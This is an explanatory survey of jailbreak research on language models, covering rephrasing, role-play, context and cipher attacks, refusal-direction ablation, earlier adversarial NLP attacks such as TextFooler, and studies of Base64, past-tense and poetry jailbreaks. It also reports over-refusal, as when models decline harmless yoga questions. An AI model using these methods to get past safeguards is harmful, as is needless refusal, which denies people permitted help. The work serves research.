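# Attacks on Language Models Through Rephrasing, Role-Play and Context

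## What the attacks are and what they act on

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a stretch of words, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and it produces an answer by repeating that step. Companies that offer these models to the public also train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what this safety training taught it to refuse. Researchers often treat jailbreaks as adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model err where a person would not, although some jailbreaks might well mislead a person too.

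Many jailbreaks use only ordinary language. The attacker rewords the request, assigns it to a fictional character, or places it in a conversation that changes how it reads. Understanding why such small changes could matter requires knowing how a model gets from words to something like meaning, and how refusal depends on the result.

### Ambiguity and context

A text is semantically ambiguous when it has several meanings. "Bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, and linguists call it a homonym because those meanings are unrelated. "Mouse" is a polyseme because its use for the computer device grew out of its use for the animal. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, cite an estimate that about 80% of English words have more than one related sense. *The Causal Structure of Semantic Ambiguities* (2022) points out that if every word had just two readings,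 a phrase of *n* words could have up to 2ⁿ, which is 1,024 for a phrase of ten words. Readers seldom notice the ambiguity because the rest of the sentence rules out nearly all of the possible readings.

Context sensitivity means that the meaning of a text depends on the text around it, and it covers more than ambiguity. "It was too small" contains no puzzling word, yet it refers to size after a sentence about a coat and to an amount of money after a sentence about a salary.

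A useful model has to handle both ambiguity and paraphrase. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking how to kill the lights in a room. A model that reacted only to the verb would refuse. This mistake is called over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one. The model must also recognize when different texts have the same meaning, or it would answer a question in one wording and fail on its paraphrase. A developer therefore can't protect a model by making it insensitive to wording and context, because it would then be unable to follow a conversation.

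### How a transformer uses the neighbours of a word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which build up the meaning of each word in stages. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed list of numbers for each, called its embedding. At this stage, "bank" has the same embedding whether it refers to a river or to money. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) describes this problem with homonyms in older systems, which had one embedding per word and no further way to tell the senses apart.

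A transformer then passes the lists through a series of layers, from a dozen in small models to several dozen in larger ones. The list of numbers for a token at a given layer is its representation. Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the representation of the token at position *i* on entering layer *l*. Leaving out some technical details, each layer makes two additions to it:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

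The first addition comes from attention, which assigns weights to the token itself and the tokens before it (the subscript 1:*i*) and mixes in information from them according to those weights. The second comes from a small neural network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the representation at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

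Attention lets neighbouring words influence how a model processes a word. Each layer contains several attention heads, which each compute their own weights. Rivière and Trott gave models of the Pythia family phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb" and measured how much weight each head placed on the adjective when processing the noun. In the smallest model, one head in the third layer gave the adjective an average weight of 0.76. When the researchers disabled the heads they had identified, the model got worse at distinguishing the two meanings of "lamb". The heads in that model were fairly brittle and depended on the cue's position and part of speech. In a model about thirty times larger, some heads were much more robust to such changes.

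Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, followed the word "bank" through GPT-2 Small, an early model with twelve layers, using a short story that contains the word four times. They split each representation into components and labelled these by hand according to the texts that activate them. The word starts with the same embedding each time. After "Maya stopped at the", its representation picks up components for finance and organisations within a few layers. After "sitting on the grassy", it picks up components for water, places and, later, sitting. The fourth occurrence is in the phrase "a bank of earth holding the river in place", which the story contrasts with a bank that has counters and vaults. A human reader takes this "bank" to mean the riverside, but the model's representation still contains finance, because "of earth" comes after the word and the model computes each representation only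 from the word itself and the text before it.

These representations also influence what the model writes next. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, took the representation of a word in one sentence and inserted it into the same place in another. When they did this in the late layers of each of the three models they studied, about 95% of the ten most likely next words matched those of the source sentence. It is less clear where in the network the senses separate. Scott and colleagues found the two uses of a word furthest apart in the middle layers, but one of their example pairs is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". The words that distinguish the senses come after "bank", so they cannot have caused the distance measured at that word. *On the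 Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, where simple classifiers trained to identify a word's sense did worse at intermediate depths and only partly recovered later. The papers disagree about depth, but preceding text does change a word's representation. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) shows this with a single adjective. In the model Phi-2, the representation of "bank" after "steep" points towards words like "slopes" and "erosion", and after "closed" towards "doors" and "branch".

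### Safety training and the refusal direction

A model trained only to continue text has little tendency to refuse requests. Safety training teaches it to refuse harmful ones. Developers show it examples of good answers, including refusals, or have people compare answers and adjust the model towards the ones they prefer. This training changes the same numerical weights that the model uses for all its other tasks. It makes the model more likely to produce certain answers after certain inputs, often starting with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", but doesn't give it a list of forbidden topics to check.

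What does that tendency look like from the inside? A representation with several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction is a line in that space along which one property varies, much as moving north on a map changes latitude and leaves longitude alone. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a line for refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its representations just after the instruction ended, at the formatting tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. They then subtracted one average from the other:

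$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t)$$

Each layer and position gives a candidate for *r*. The team kept the one that best controlled refusal on another set of instructions while changing other behaviour least.

An average difference could be a by-product of refusal rather than a cause, so the researchers tested the effects of removing the direction and of adding it. To remove it, they subtracted the part of every representation that lies along *r*. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests then mostly stopped refusing and gave unsafe answers. Adding *r* made models refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The pattern held in all 13 open chat models they tried, which ranged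 from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction hardly changed general ability. The largest Llama 3 model scored 79.9 before the removal and 79.8 after it on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell by 2.3 points.

In these models, then, refusal is fairly separate from the ability to understand language, and a model can lose the first while keeping the second. A change of wording may therefore be able to switch off refusal without impairing comprehension. This doesn't establish that jailbreaks work that way, partly because the name "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect, not what it represents. Arditi and colleagues allow that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, and Zhao and colleagues argue that harmfulness has its own direction.

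Refusal does not seem to depend on a single direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including crime, hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Typical pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. With the safety direction removed, the models still refused roughly a third to a half of the prompts in the sets unrelated to safety. Yet adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more harmful and harmless requests alike, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises other work that describes a cone of infinitely many directions, each able to control refusal. So several directions seem to control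 refusal, largely through the same mechanism. All of this evidence comes from open models, since researchers need access to the internal numbers, and it may not apply to the largest commercial models.

### Three families of attack, and two that differ from them

Suppose a bookshop has trained its assistant never to reveal who did it in a certain detective novel.

A rephrasing attack keeps the request's meaning but changes its wording, style or grammar. The customer avoids the word "murderer" and asks which guest leaves the house in handcuffs. A role-play attack assigns the model a character or a fictional scene in which the request seems to belong. The customer might ask the assistant to play the retired inspector reminiscing about the case. A context attack works through the text or conversation around the request. The customer discusses the plot chapter by chapter, asking harmless questions,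 until only the last chapter remains and "what happens next?" is the question the assistant isn't allowed to answer.

Two other kinds of jailbreak work without ordinary language. A suffix attack appends a machine-optimised and usually meaningless string to the request. A cipher attack encodes the request, for example by replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet. Arditi and colleagues compared one suffix with random strings of the same length on one small Qwen model. The refusal direction stayed strongly active with the random strings, but the optimised suffix reduced it to about the level seen with harmless requests. The attention heads that contribute most to refusal also shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. Such a suffix looks odd, so a filter that flags improbable text can catch it. Paraphrases and stories don't look odd in this way, and the model must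 still be able to understand them.

Published classifications divide these attacks differently. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) sort jailbreaks into seven families. Role-play and fiction are one family, and gradual escalation over several turns falls under what they call data poisoning. They group paraphrase with ciphers as ways of distorting the surface of a request. That grouping hides a difference that matters for questions about meaning, because a paraphrase, unlike a cipher, can be read without decoding.

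Real attacks also mix the families. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack an Italian model, Minerva-7B, and most of the resulting 1,364 conversations needed several labels. Role-play and fiction appeared in about half of them. Attacks succeeded in 15.1% of the conversations with that label, 9.4% of those with paraphrase or encoding, and 6.4% of those where the student simply asked. This is only a rough ranking of the families, because the labels overlap and the last figure is based on 7 successes in 110 tries.

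Comparisons of attacks rely on three terms. A judge is the person or model that decides from a response whether an attack succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that, according to a judge, obtained the forbidden content, though how well this measures real harm is disputed. An attack transfers if it is made for one model (the source) and succeeds on another (the target).

The success rates of all these attacks vary a great deal by model. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. A cipher attack succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on OpenAI's o1-mini and 68% on an early Mistral model. A context attack spread over several turns had success rates from 25% to 79.5%. When they carried the attacks over to three other models, the context attack still worked about 31% of the time and the cipher attack about 4%. One plausible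 reason is that the target model must be able to decode the cipher, while any chat model can follow a conversation.

Researchers have proposed four broad explanations of why rewording, role-play and context get past safety training:

- **Too few wordings covered.** Safety training included only some of the ways of making a harmful request, so an unfamiliar wording falls outside what the model learned to refuse, a hypothesis that goes by the name of mismatched generalisation.
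- **Refusal overridden.** The model did learn to refuse the request, but another trained tendency, such as following instructions or staying in character, outweighs the refusal, which is the hypothesis of competing objectives.
- **Meaning changed by context.** The surrounding text alters the model's representation of the request, so that it no longer resembles the requests that training taught the model to refuse.
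- **Intent not settled by the text.** The same words can come from a novelist and from a criminal, and no reading of the words alone, however good, can tell which of them is asking.

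## Adversarial wording in earlier language systems

For several years before chat models learned to refuse requests, researchers changed the wording of texts to make language systems fail. Between about 2017 and 2022, they targeted programs with narrower jobs, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, answering questions about a paragraph, or translating sentences. These programs had no safety training to get around. An attack succeeded if the program made a mistake about a text that people still understood, so this work tested fairly directly whether models misread.

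It also led to the claim that language models rely on surface patterns, which are features of the wording, such as which words tend to occur together, that usually accompany the right answer but do not guarantee it. Such a model can do well on an ordinary test because the test texts usually come from the same source as the training texts and contain the same patterns. It fails when someone deliberately words the text to break those patterns.

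### Distractor sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked systems that answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph with a short excerpt from it. According to one paragraph, the quarterback John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, one system correctly answered "John Elway". The researchers then added a sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The system changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

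A program drafted these sentences by swapping names, numbers and adjectives in the question for similar or opposite ones, so that the new question would be about something else. It then picked a false answer of the right type, such as a person's name for a "who" question, and combined the new question and false answer into a statement. Paid online workers corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true answer. Up to five versions remained for each question, and the researchers counted the most damaging one.

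Adding a sentence to the passage lowered the average F1 score of sixteen systems from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, and a perfect score is 100. Picking the worst of several versions of the sentence exaggerates the effect somewhat, but with one chosen at random the average was still only about 47. People who answered the same questions dropped from 92.6 to 89.2. For four of the systems, 96.6% of wrong answers came from the added sentence. The figure for people was 27.3%, so most of their mistakes were ordinary slips.

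The systems apparently favoured the sentence that shared the most words with the question. One of them answered correctly despite the distractor more often when four consecutive words of the question appeared in the original paragraph. It also did better on short questions, where changing a single word leaves the distractor with little in common with the question. Grammar hardly mattered, since ten words of gibberish, chosen by trial and error from common words and the words of the question, lowered the average score of four systems to about 7.

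Jia and Liang called this weakness overstability, the tendency to treat two texts as equivalent although their meanings differ. Its opposite is oversensitivity, where a model gives different answers to texts that mean the same. Training on distractors seemed to help at first, raising one system's score under attack from 34.8 to 70.4. When the researchers moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, the score dropped to 39.2. The system had probably learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and to reject the particular false answers from training.

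### Paraphrases that change the answer

Jia and Liang had avoided paraphrases because most edits to a sentence change its meaning. The following year, two teams used machine translation to produce paraphrases, because translating a sentence into another language and back often gives a new wording with roughly the same content.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, collected paraphrases that changed a system's answer and generalised them into search-and-replace rules. In a system that answers questions about pictures, replacing "what" with "which" before a noun made 3.9% of the correct answers wrong. Replacing "color" with "colour" made 2.2% wrong, and in one case changed the answer about a tray's colour from pink to green. A system that answers questions about text gave the correct length of the Rhine, 1,230 km, but answered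 "more than 1,050,000" when the question ended with two question marks.

Each rule affected only a few per cent of the answers, but four together changed more than 10% of the correct answers about pictures. Some of the causes were simple. No question in the picture system's training data began with "which", and the trouble with "colour" probably came from data written by Americans. Both are gaps in the wordings the system learned from, much like the gaps in safety training that one explanation of jailbreaks assumes.

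People had to check the rules because automatic paraphrasing makes mistakes. The researchers asked 26 people trained in the field to review twenty rules for each of two tasks. On average, these experts accepted about 17 rules for film reviews as preserving the meaning, but fewer than 9 for questions about pictures. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in". The accepted rules changed 14.2% of the correct answers about pictures and 10.9% of the correct judgements of reviews, while the experts' own rules changed only about 3% in each task. Retraining on the accepted rules fixed most of these errors. The picture system's error rate on questions altered by those rules fell from 12.6% to 1.4%, with little change on ordinary questions.

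In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) changed the structure of sentences instead of single words. They trained a network on millions of paraphrase pairs to rewrite a sentence to fit a given grammatical outline. The network turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". A classifier that had labelled the first version correctly mislabelled the second.

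The team tried ten outlines per sentence and called a sentence broken if the classifier got the original right and at least one rewrite wrong. This happened with 41.8% of film review sentences and 33.8% of the examples in a test of entailment, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Translating sentences into another language and back, which mostly swapped words and kept the structure, broke about 20% in both tests. Not all of these were real errors, because people gave the rewritten text its original label in only about 77% of cases. If the invalid rewrites are spread evenly, roughly a third of the review sentences and a quarter of the entailment examples remain broken. Adding such paraphrases to the training data lowered the raw figures to 31.4% and 19.8%, though the researchers tested this only with the outlines they had used in training.

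### TextFooler and synonym substitution

Replacing words with synonyms is easier than rewriting whole sentences, and it became one of the most common ways to attack classifiers. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a widely used attack of this kind. It needs only the classifier's predictions and confidence scores, not access to its internals.

TextFooler first ranks the words of a text by importance. It deletes each word in turn and measures how much the classifier's confidence in the correct label drops. If $F_Y(X)$ is the confidence in the correct label *Y* for text *X*, and $X_{\setminus w_i}$ is the text without the word $w_i$, the importance of that word is

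$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i}).$$

Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that a review is negative, but only 60% confident after the word "contrived" is deleted. TextFooler then gives "contrived" an importance score of 0.35, the drop in confidence. If deleting a word changes the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in confidence in the new label to the score.

TextFooler then goes through the words in order of importance, skipping words like "the". For each word, it looks up as many as 50 others with similar embeddings and keeps those with the same part of speech. It tries each candidate in the sentence, uses a separate neural network to estimate the new sentence's similarity to the original, and discards candidates that change the sentence too much. If any remaining candidate makes the classifier give a wrong label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar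 and stops. Otherwise, it uses the candidate that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word.

In one film review, the attack changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", which reversed the classifier's prediction. The strongest model the team attacked was BERT, a transformer that was among the best for such tasks at the time. The table gives its accuracy before and after the attack.

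| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| Film reviews, full length | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| News topics | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% |
| Entailment (image captions) | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% |

Much of the attack's effect came from how it ranked words. When Jin and colleagues changed the same number of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on three of the tasks stayed between 59.2% and 80.8%. A few words therefore had a large influence on BERT's decisions.

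The attack only partly carried over to other classifiers. On texts that had fooled one classifier, the others were 49.4% to 67.7% accurate for image captions and 74.9% to 90.2% accurate for full-length film reviews.

Jin and colleagues also had people check samples of the altered texts. People gave the altered text the same label as the original in 92% of film review sentences and 85% of caption pairs. They rated the similarity of the two versions at 0.91 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers found some faulty substitutions, such as "testify" for "shows" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money to another. They also pointed out that replacing "kid" with "girl" can change the right answer in an entailment test, because a running kid need not be a girl.

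### An attack on ambiguous words

Synonym attacks replace a word and leave its context unchanged. Emelin, Titov and Sennrich (2020), in *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks*, instead kept an ambiguous word and changed the words near it, which makes their study the clearest early example of an attack that exploits ambiguity.

The researchers started with the sentence "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988". Google Translate rendered "spring" in German as *Quelle*, a source of water. Without "hot", it correctly used *Frühling*, the season. A person can tell from the year that "spring" means the season. Translation systems of this kind process the whole source sentence before they produce a translation, so "1988" was available to the system, but it still translated "spring" to fit "hot". The researchers suspected that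 "hot" and "spring" had appeared together in its training data mostly in sentences about water.

To test this idea, they measured how strongly the words of a sentence point towards each sense of an ambiguous noun. They called any word that occurs with the noun in the training data an attractor towards the sense it occurs with. For "spring", common attractors towards the season were "summer" and "winter", and common attractors towards the water source were "hot" and "water". In the simpler of two versions of the measure, the bias of a sentence *S* towards a sense *c* is the average

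$$\mathrm{DB}(S,c) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|}\mathrm{Count}(w_i,c),$$

where |*S*| is the number of words in the sentence and Count($w_i$, *c*) is how often the word $w_i$ occurs in the training data together with the noun in sense *c*. The ambiguous noun itself adds nothing to the sum. Subtracting the bias towards the right sense from the bias towards the strongest wrong one gives a prediction. The higher the result, the more likely a mistranslation.

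A calculation with invented counts shows how one adjective can reverse the balance. Suppose "hot" occurs 20 times with "spring" as the season and 200 times with "spring" as a water source. Suppose the other words of the sentence together occur 100 times with the season and 40 times with the water source. Without "hot" the sentence has nine words, and with it ten:

$$\text{without "hot":}\quad \frac{40}{9}-\frac{100}{9}\approx -6.7 \qquad\qquad \text{with "hot":}\quad \frac{40+200}{10}-\frac{100+20}{10}=12$$

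The negative result favours the season, and the positive result favours the water source. The year hardly affects the sum, because this kind of count does not weight words by how decisive they are.

The researchers trained translation systems of three designs, one of them a transformer, on film subtitles and on news. The measure predicted the systems' errors well, with correlations of about 0.7, which means that a randomly chosen mistranslated sentence has a higher score than a randomly chosen correctly translated one in roughly 85% of cases. On the 3,000 test sentences with the highest scores, the systems chose the wrong sense up to 6.1 times as often as on random sentences. The transformer, which did best, picked the right sense in up to 96% of random sentences, but in only 77% to 82% of those predicted to be hard.

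The rarity of some word senses explains part of this. A rare sense has few attractors because it seldom occurs, and translation systems are known to do badly on rare senses. The sentences Emelin and colleagues collected with the rarest senses overlapped with the predicted hard cases by 72.6% for subtitles and 64.4% for news. The prediction alone therefore can't separate the effect of misleading neighbours from that of rare senses.

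The attack separates them better because it adds or replaces one adjective and leaves the noun and its meaning alone. The researchers chose adjectives that suggested the wrong sense of the noun, but used only those that the training data already contained next to the noun in its correct sense. They also rejected sentences that a language model scored as much less probable than the original. In a sentence about a driver who opens the boot of a car and takes out flowers, adding "large" before "boot" made a system translate "boot" as the German word for footwear. The attack counted as successful only if the system had translated the noun correctly before the change and then switched to the sense that the adjective suggested.

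By this strict standard, the attack succeeded in 4.62% to 24.39% of cases, depending on the system and the type of text. Choosing adjectives by their bias worked up to 4.25 times as well as choosing at random, so the counts help to predict which adjectives will mislead a system. Two bilingual judges picked the wrong sense of the noun in 11.23% of the altered sentences, compared with 11.45% of unaltered sentences from the predicted hard cases. They rated the altered sentences 3.94 out of 5 for naturalness, against 4.18 for the unaltered ones, although they often disagreed about these ratings.

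The same attack rarely worked on two different systems. To measure the overlap, Emelin and colleagues divided the number of attacks that worked on both systems by the number that worked on at least one. Between systems of different design, the overlap was 10.1% to 18.2% for subtitles and 5.7% to 9.1% for news. They then trained the transformer a second time on the same data, changing only the random numbers from which training starts. The overlap between the two versions was 25.2% for subtitles and 12.4% for news.

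This measure makes transfer look a little rarer than it is. If equally many attacks work on each of two systems, an overlap of 25.2% means that about 40% of the attacks that work on one also work on the other. Still, most attacks failed to transfer between two systems that differed only in their random starting point. Which word associations mislead a system seems to depend partly on chance, which makes the transfer of jailbreaks between chat models more puzzling. Jia and Liang's distractor sentences transferred much better, perhaps because all the systems they were tested on gave weight to words shared with the question.

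### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

When rewording a text changes a classifier's answer, the new answer is a mistake only if the correct answer has stayed the same. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that synonym attacks often failed this condition. People rated whether the changes preserved a text's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of an earlier synonym attack 2.70, both well below the 4 that the team considered acceptable. In one film review, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", so a classifier that labelled the new version negative would hardly be wrong.

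Jin and colleagues had reported much better ratings, but they had asked whether two sentences were similar. People may call sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. In half of TextFooler's texts, an automatic grammar checker also found more errors than in the original. Readers who saw original and altered review sentences in random order could tell which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

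Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler with stricter limits. They required the new words and sentences to be more similar to the originals, and used a grammar checker to reject faulty texts. People's ratings of the result rose to about 4. Across five tasks, the attack success rate fell from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8%. When the team dropped only the stricter limit on word similarity, the success rate rose to at least 52.9% on every task. Most of TextFooler's success had therefore depended on replacement words that were not close enough in meaning to the originals.

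The loose limits had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's higher published success rate suggested that it searched for replacements better than the earlier synonym attack did. Under equal limits, the earlier attack's search succeeded slightly more often, although it needed over 40 times as many queries to the classifier.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined whether the replacement words were really synonyms. They began with an attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. The attack did not check which sense a sentence used. "Recommend" can mean to praise something or to push for it, and "urge" is a synonym only in the second sense, so "I highly recommend it" could become "I highly urge it". Of 26,600 replacements, 20.2%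 were synonyms in the right sense and 75.4% were synonyms in a wrong one. These shares are approximate because a program assigned the senses, and such programs make errors. But the gap is wide, and it means that attacks meant to test how well models read often ignored which sense of a word was in use.

TextFooler's source of synonyms was no better. Among the 30 words closest to a given word, Chiang and Lee found on average about one synonym, usually for the wrong sense of the word. They didn't have people rate the rest, some of which may have been acceptable in context.

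The filters that should have caught bad replacements also worked poorly. The word similarity score was only slightly better than chance at telling synonyms that fit the word's sense in the sentence from those that didn't. The sentence similarity score gave nearly the same values to synonym and antonym replacements. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each correct sentence, the grammar checker reported fewer than one error per sentence.

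These faults also affect the stricter attack of Morris and colleagues. Its high similarity limits favoured different forms of the same word, which are often ungrammatical, and the grammar checker missed many of them, so some of the remaining successes were invalid. The limits also didn't separate good synonyms from bad ones, so they must have rejected some good ones, and an attack that kept those would have succeeded more often. The range of 5.3% to 14.8% is therefore a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

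"I highly urge it" is a poor paraphrase, but it still sounds like praise, so a classifier that labels it negative is wrong. High success rates on such texts are evidence that a few odd words can make a classifier err, but only weak evidence that it fails on fair paraphrases, which is what matters for rephrasing attacks.

### What survives

Evidence beyond the synonym attacks also supports the claim that these systems relied on surface patterns. Jia and Liang checked 100 of the distractor sentences that had misled one system and found only one that could count as an answer to the question. Contractions and British spellings don't change a question's meaning. In the word-sense attack, the judges understood the altered nouns about as well as the unaltered ones, and the success rates were modest. The evidence is strongest where the researchers made small changes and had people check the results.

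Valid word-for-word attacks also exist. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, studied film reviews in which 43 online workers had replaced single words to mislead a classifier. An earlier study by the same group found the workers less successful than automated attacks, but the difference disappeared when the altered reviews also had to keep their sentiment, be grammatical and sound natural. The workers needed about 11 queries to the classifier per example, while one of the automated attacks needed about 140,000. The workers' replacements were also closer in meaning to the original words than those of three of the four automated attacks.

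Unlike the workers, the automated attacks also tended to replace common words with much rarer ones, such as "annoying" with "galling". TextFooler's replacements were typically about twelve times rarer in the classifier's training texts than the words they replaced, while the workers' were less than twice as rare. Some of the automated attacks may therefore have succeeded because the new words were rare in the training texts, and not because the classifier handled familiar words badly.

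## Rephrasing, and the view that safety training covers too few wordings

A language model learns to understand text in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by learning to continue letters, ballads, court reports, textbooks and chat logs. It learns to refuse harmful requests later, in safety training, from fewer and far less varied examples. It may therefore understand some wordings of a harmful request that it has not learned to refuse.

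The bookshop's assistant, for instance, may have learned to keep the ending secret from examples such as "Who did it?" and "How does the book end?" Its pretraining data also included thousands of ballads, so it can understand a customer who asks in rhyming couplets which guest will sleep in the sheriff's cell. But none of its safety examples showed it refusing a request in rhyme.

On this view, a wording succeeds when it is different enough from the safety training examples to avoid refusal but clear enough for the model to follow. More capable models can follow more wordings, so the range of successful wordings may grow as models improve, unless safety training also covers more of them.

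### The 2023 hypothesis and its first tests

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) called this mismatched generalisation. It also proposed a second explanation, competing objectives, in which other trained tendencies, such as following instructions or continuing a text in a likely way, override refusal.

Their clearest example of mismatched generalisation was Base64, a standard way of writing any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models probably learn it in pretraining, but safety examples are unlikely to include it. The researchers encoded 32 harmful requests in Base64 and asked for answers in the same code. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3%, and 91% of its responses were unclear, apparently because it could not read the code. GPT-4's greater ability therefore brought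 a new weakness, as the view predicts.

Base64 was one of 30 methods that Wei and colleagues tried on these two models and on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The 32 requests came from the companies' own safety tests, and the researchers labelled every response by hand. When asked directly, GPT-4 complied with one request and Claude with none. One combination of techniques succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude, and did about as well on 317 further requests that weren't used to design it. Each of the 32 requests succeeded on every model with at least one method.

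These high figures do not support one hypothesis over the other, because the combined attack used both an encoding and instructions about how to begin and style the answer. Encodings alone succeeded much less often. A simple letter substitution succeeded on 16% of the requests with GPT-4 and 3% with Claude, and most of the other responses were unclear. The evidence for competing objectives was cleaner, since the researchers could change one detail at a time. GPT-4 complied with seven of the 32 requests when told to begin its answer with an enthusiastic opening, but with only two when told to begin with "Hello!"

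Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not remove either weakness, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the models they protect. They acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because the companies had not published their safety training. Their attacks included hardly any rewording in ordinary language. Even the one labelled "poems" asks for several unrelated poems along with a prose answer to the harmful request.

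### Tense, verse and tone

A year later, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that rewording harmful requests in the past tense was enough to obtain forbidden content. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each of 100 harmful requests into a question about the past, as in changing "How do I bake sourdough bread?" to "How did people bake sourdough bread?" They allowed 20 rewordings per request and counted a success if any of them obtained the forbidden content.

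With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack success rate on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, rose from 1% for direct requests to 88%. It rose from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. With a stricter judge, the rates for GPT-4o and Claude were 65% and 25%. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

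Allowing 20 attempts inflates the comparison with a direct request, but a single past-tense question already succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the probability of a request failing all 20 times would be 0.43²⁰, or less than one in ten million. In fact, 12 of the 100 requests failed every time, so success depended heavily on the request as well as the wording. The success rate was lower for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that such requests contain more conspicuous words, which are enough to trigger a refusal in any tense.

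They also ran the most direct test of the coverage view, by supplying the missing wordings. They retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. When these examples made up 2% of the retraining data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%. Over-refusal, measured on harmless requests about similar topics, rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the attack stopped working, but over-refusal reached 22%. At 2%, at least, the model seems to have learned something about the past tense and not just a general reluctance to answer.

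Poetry departs further from ordinary requests. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (November 2025) wrote 20 harmful requests as poems in English or Italian and sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine providers. The average success rate was 62%, ranging from 0% for OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano to 100% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Twenty poems are a small sample, however, and the writers may have used techniques besides verse to make them effective.

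The second set provides better evidence because it has a prose baseline. The team took 1,200 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers 12 kinds of harm, and had the model DeepSeek-R1 turn each into verse, using five of the handwritten poems as style examples. The attack success rate rose from 8.1% for the prose prompts to 43.1% for the poems. Results varied widely between providers.

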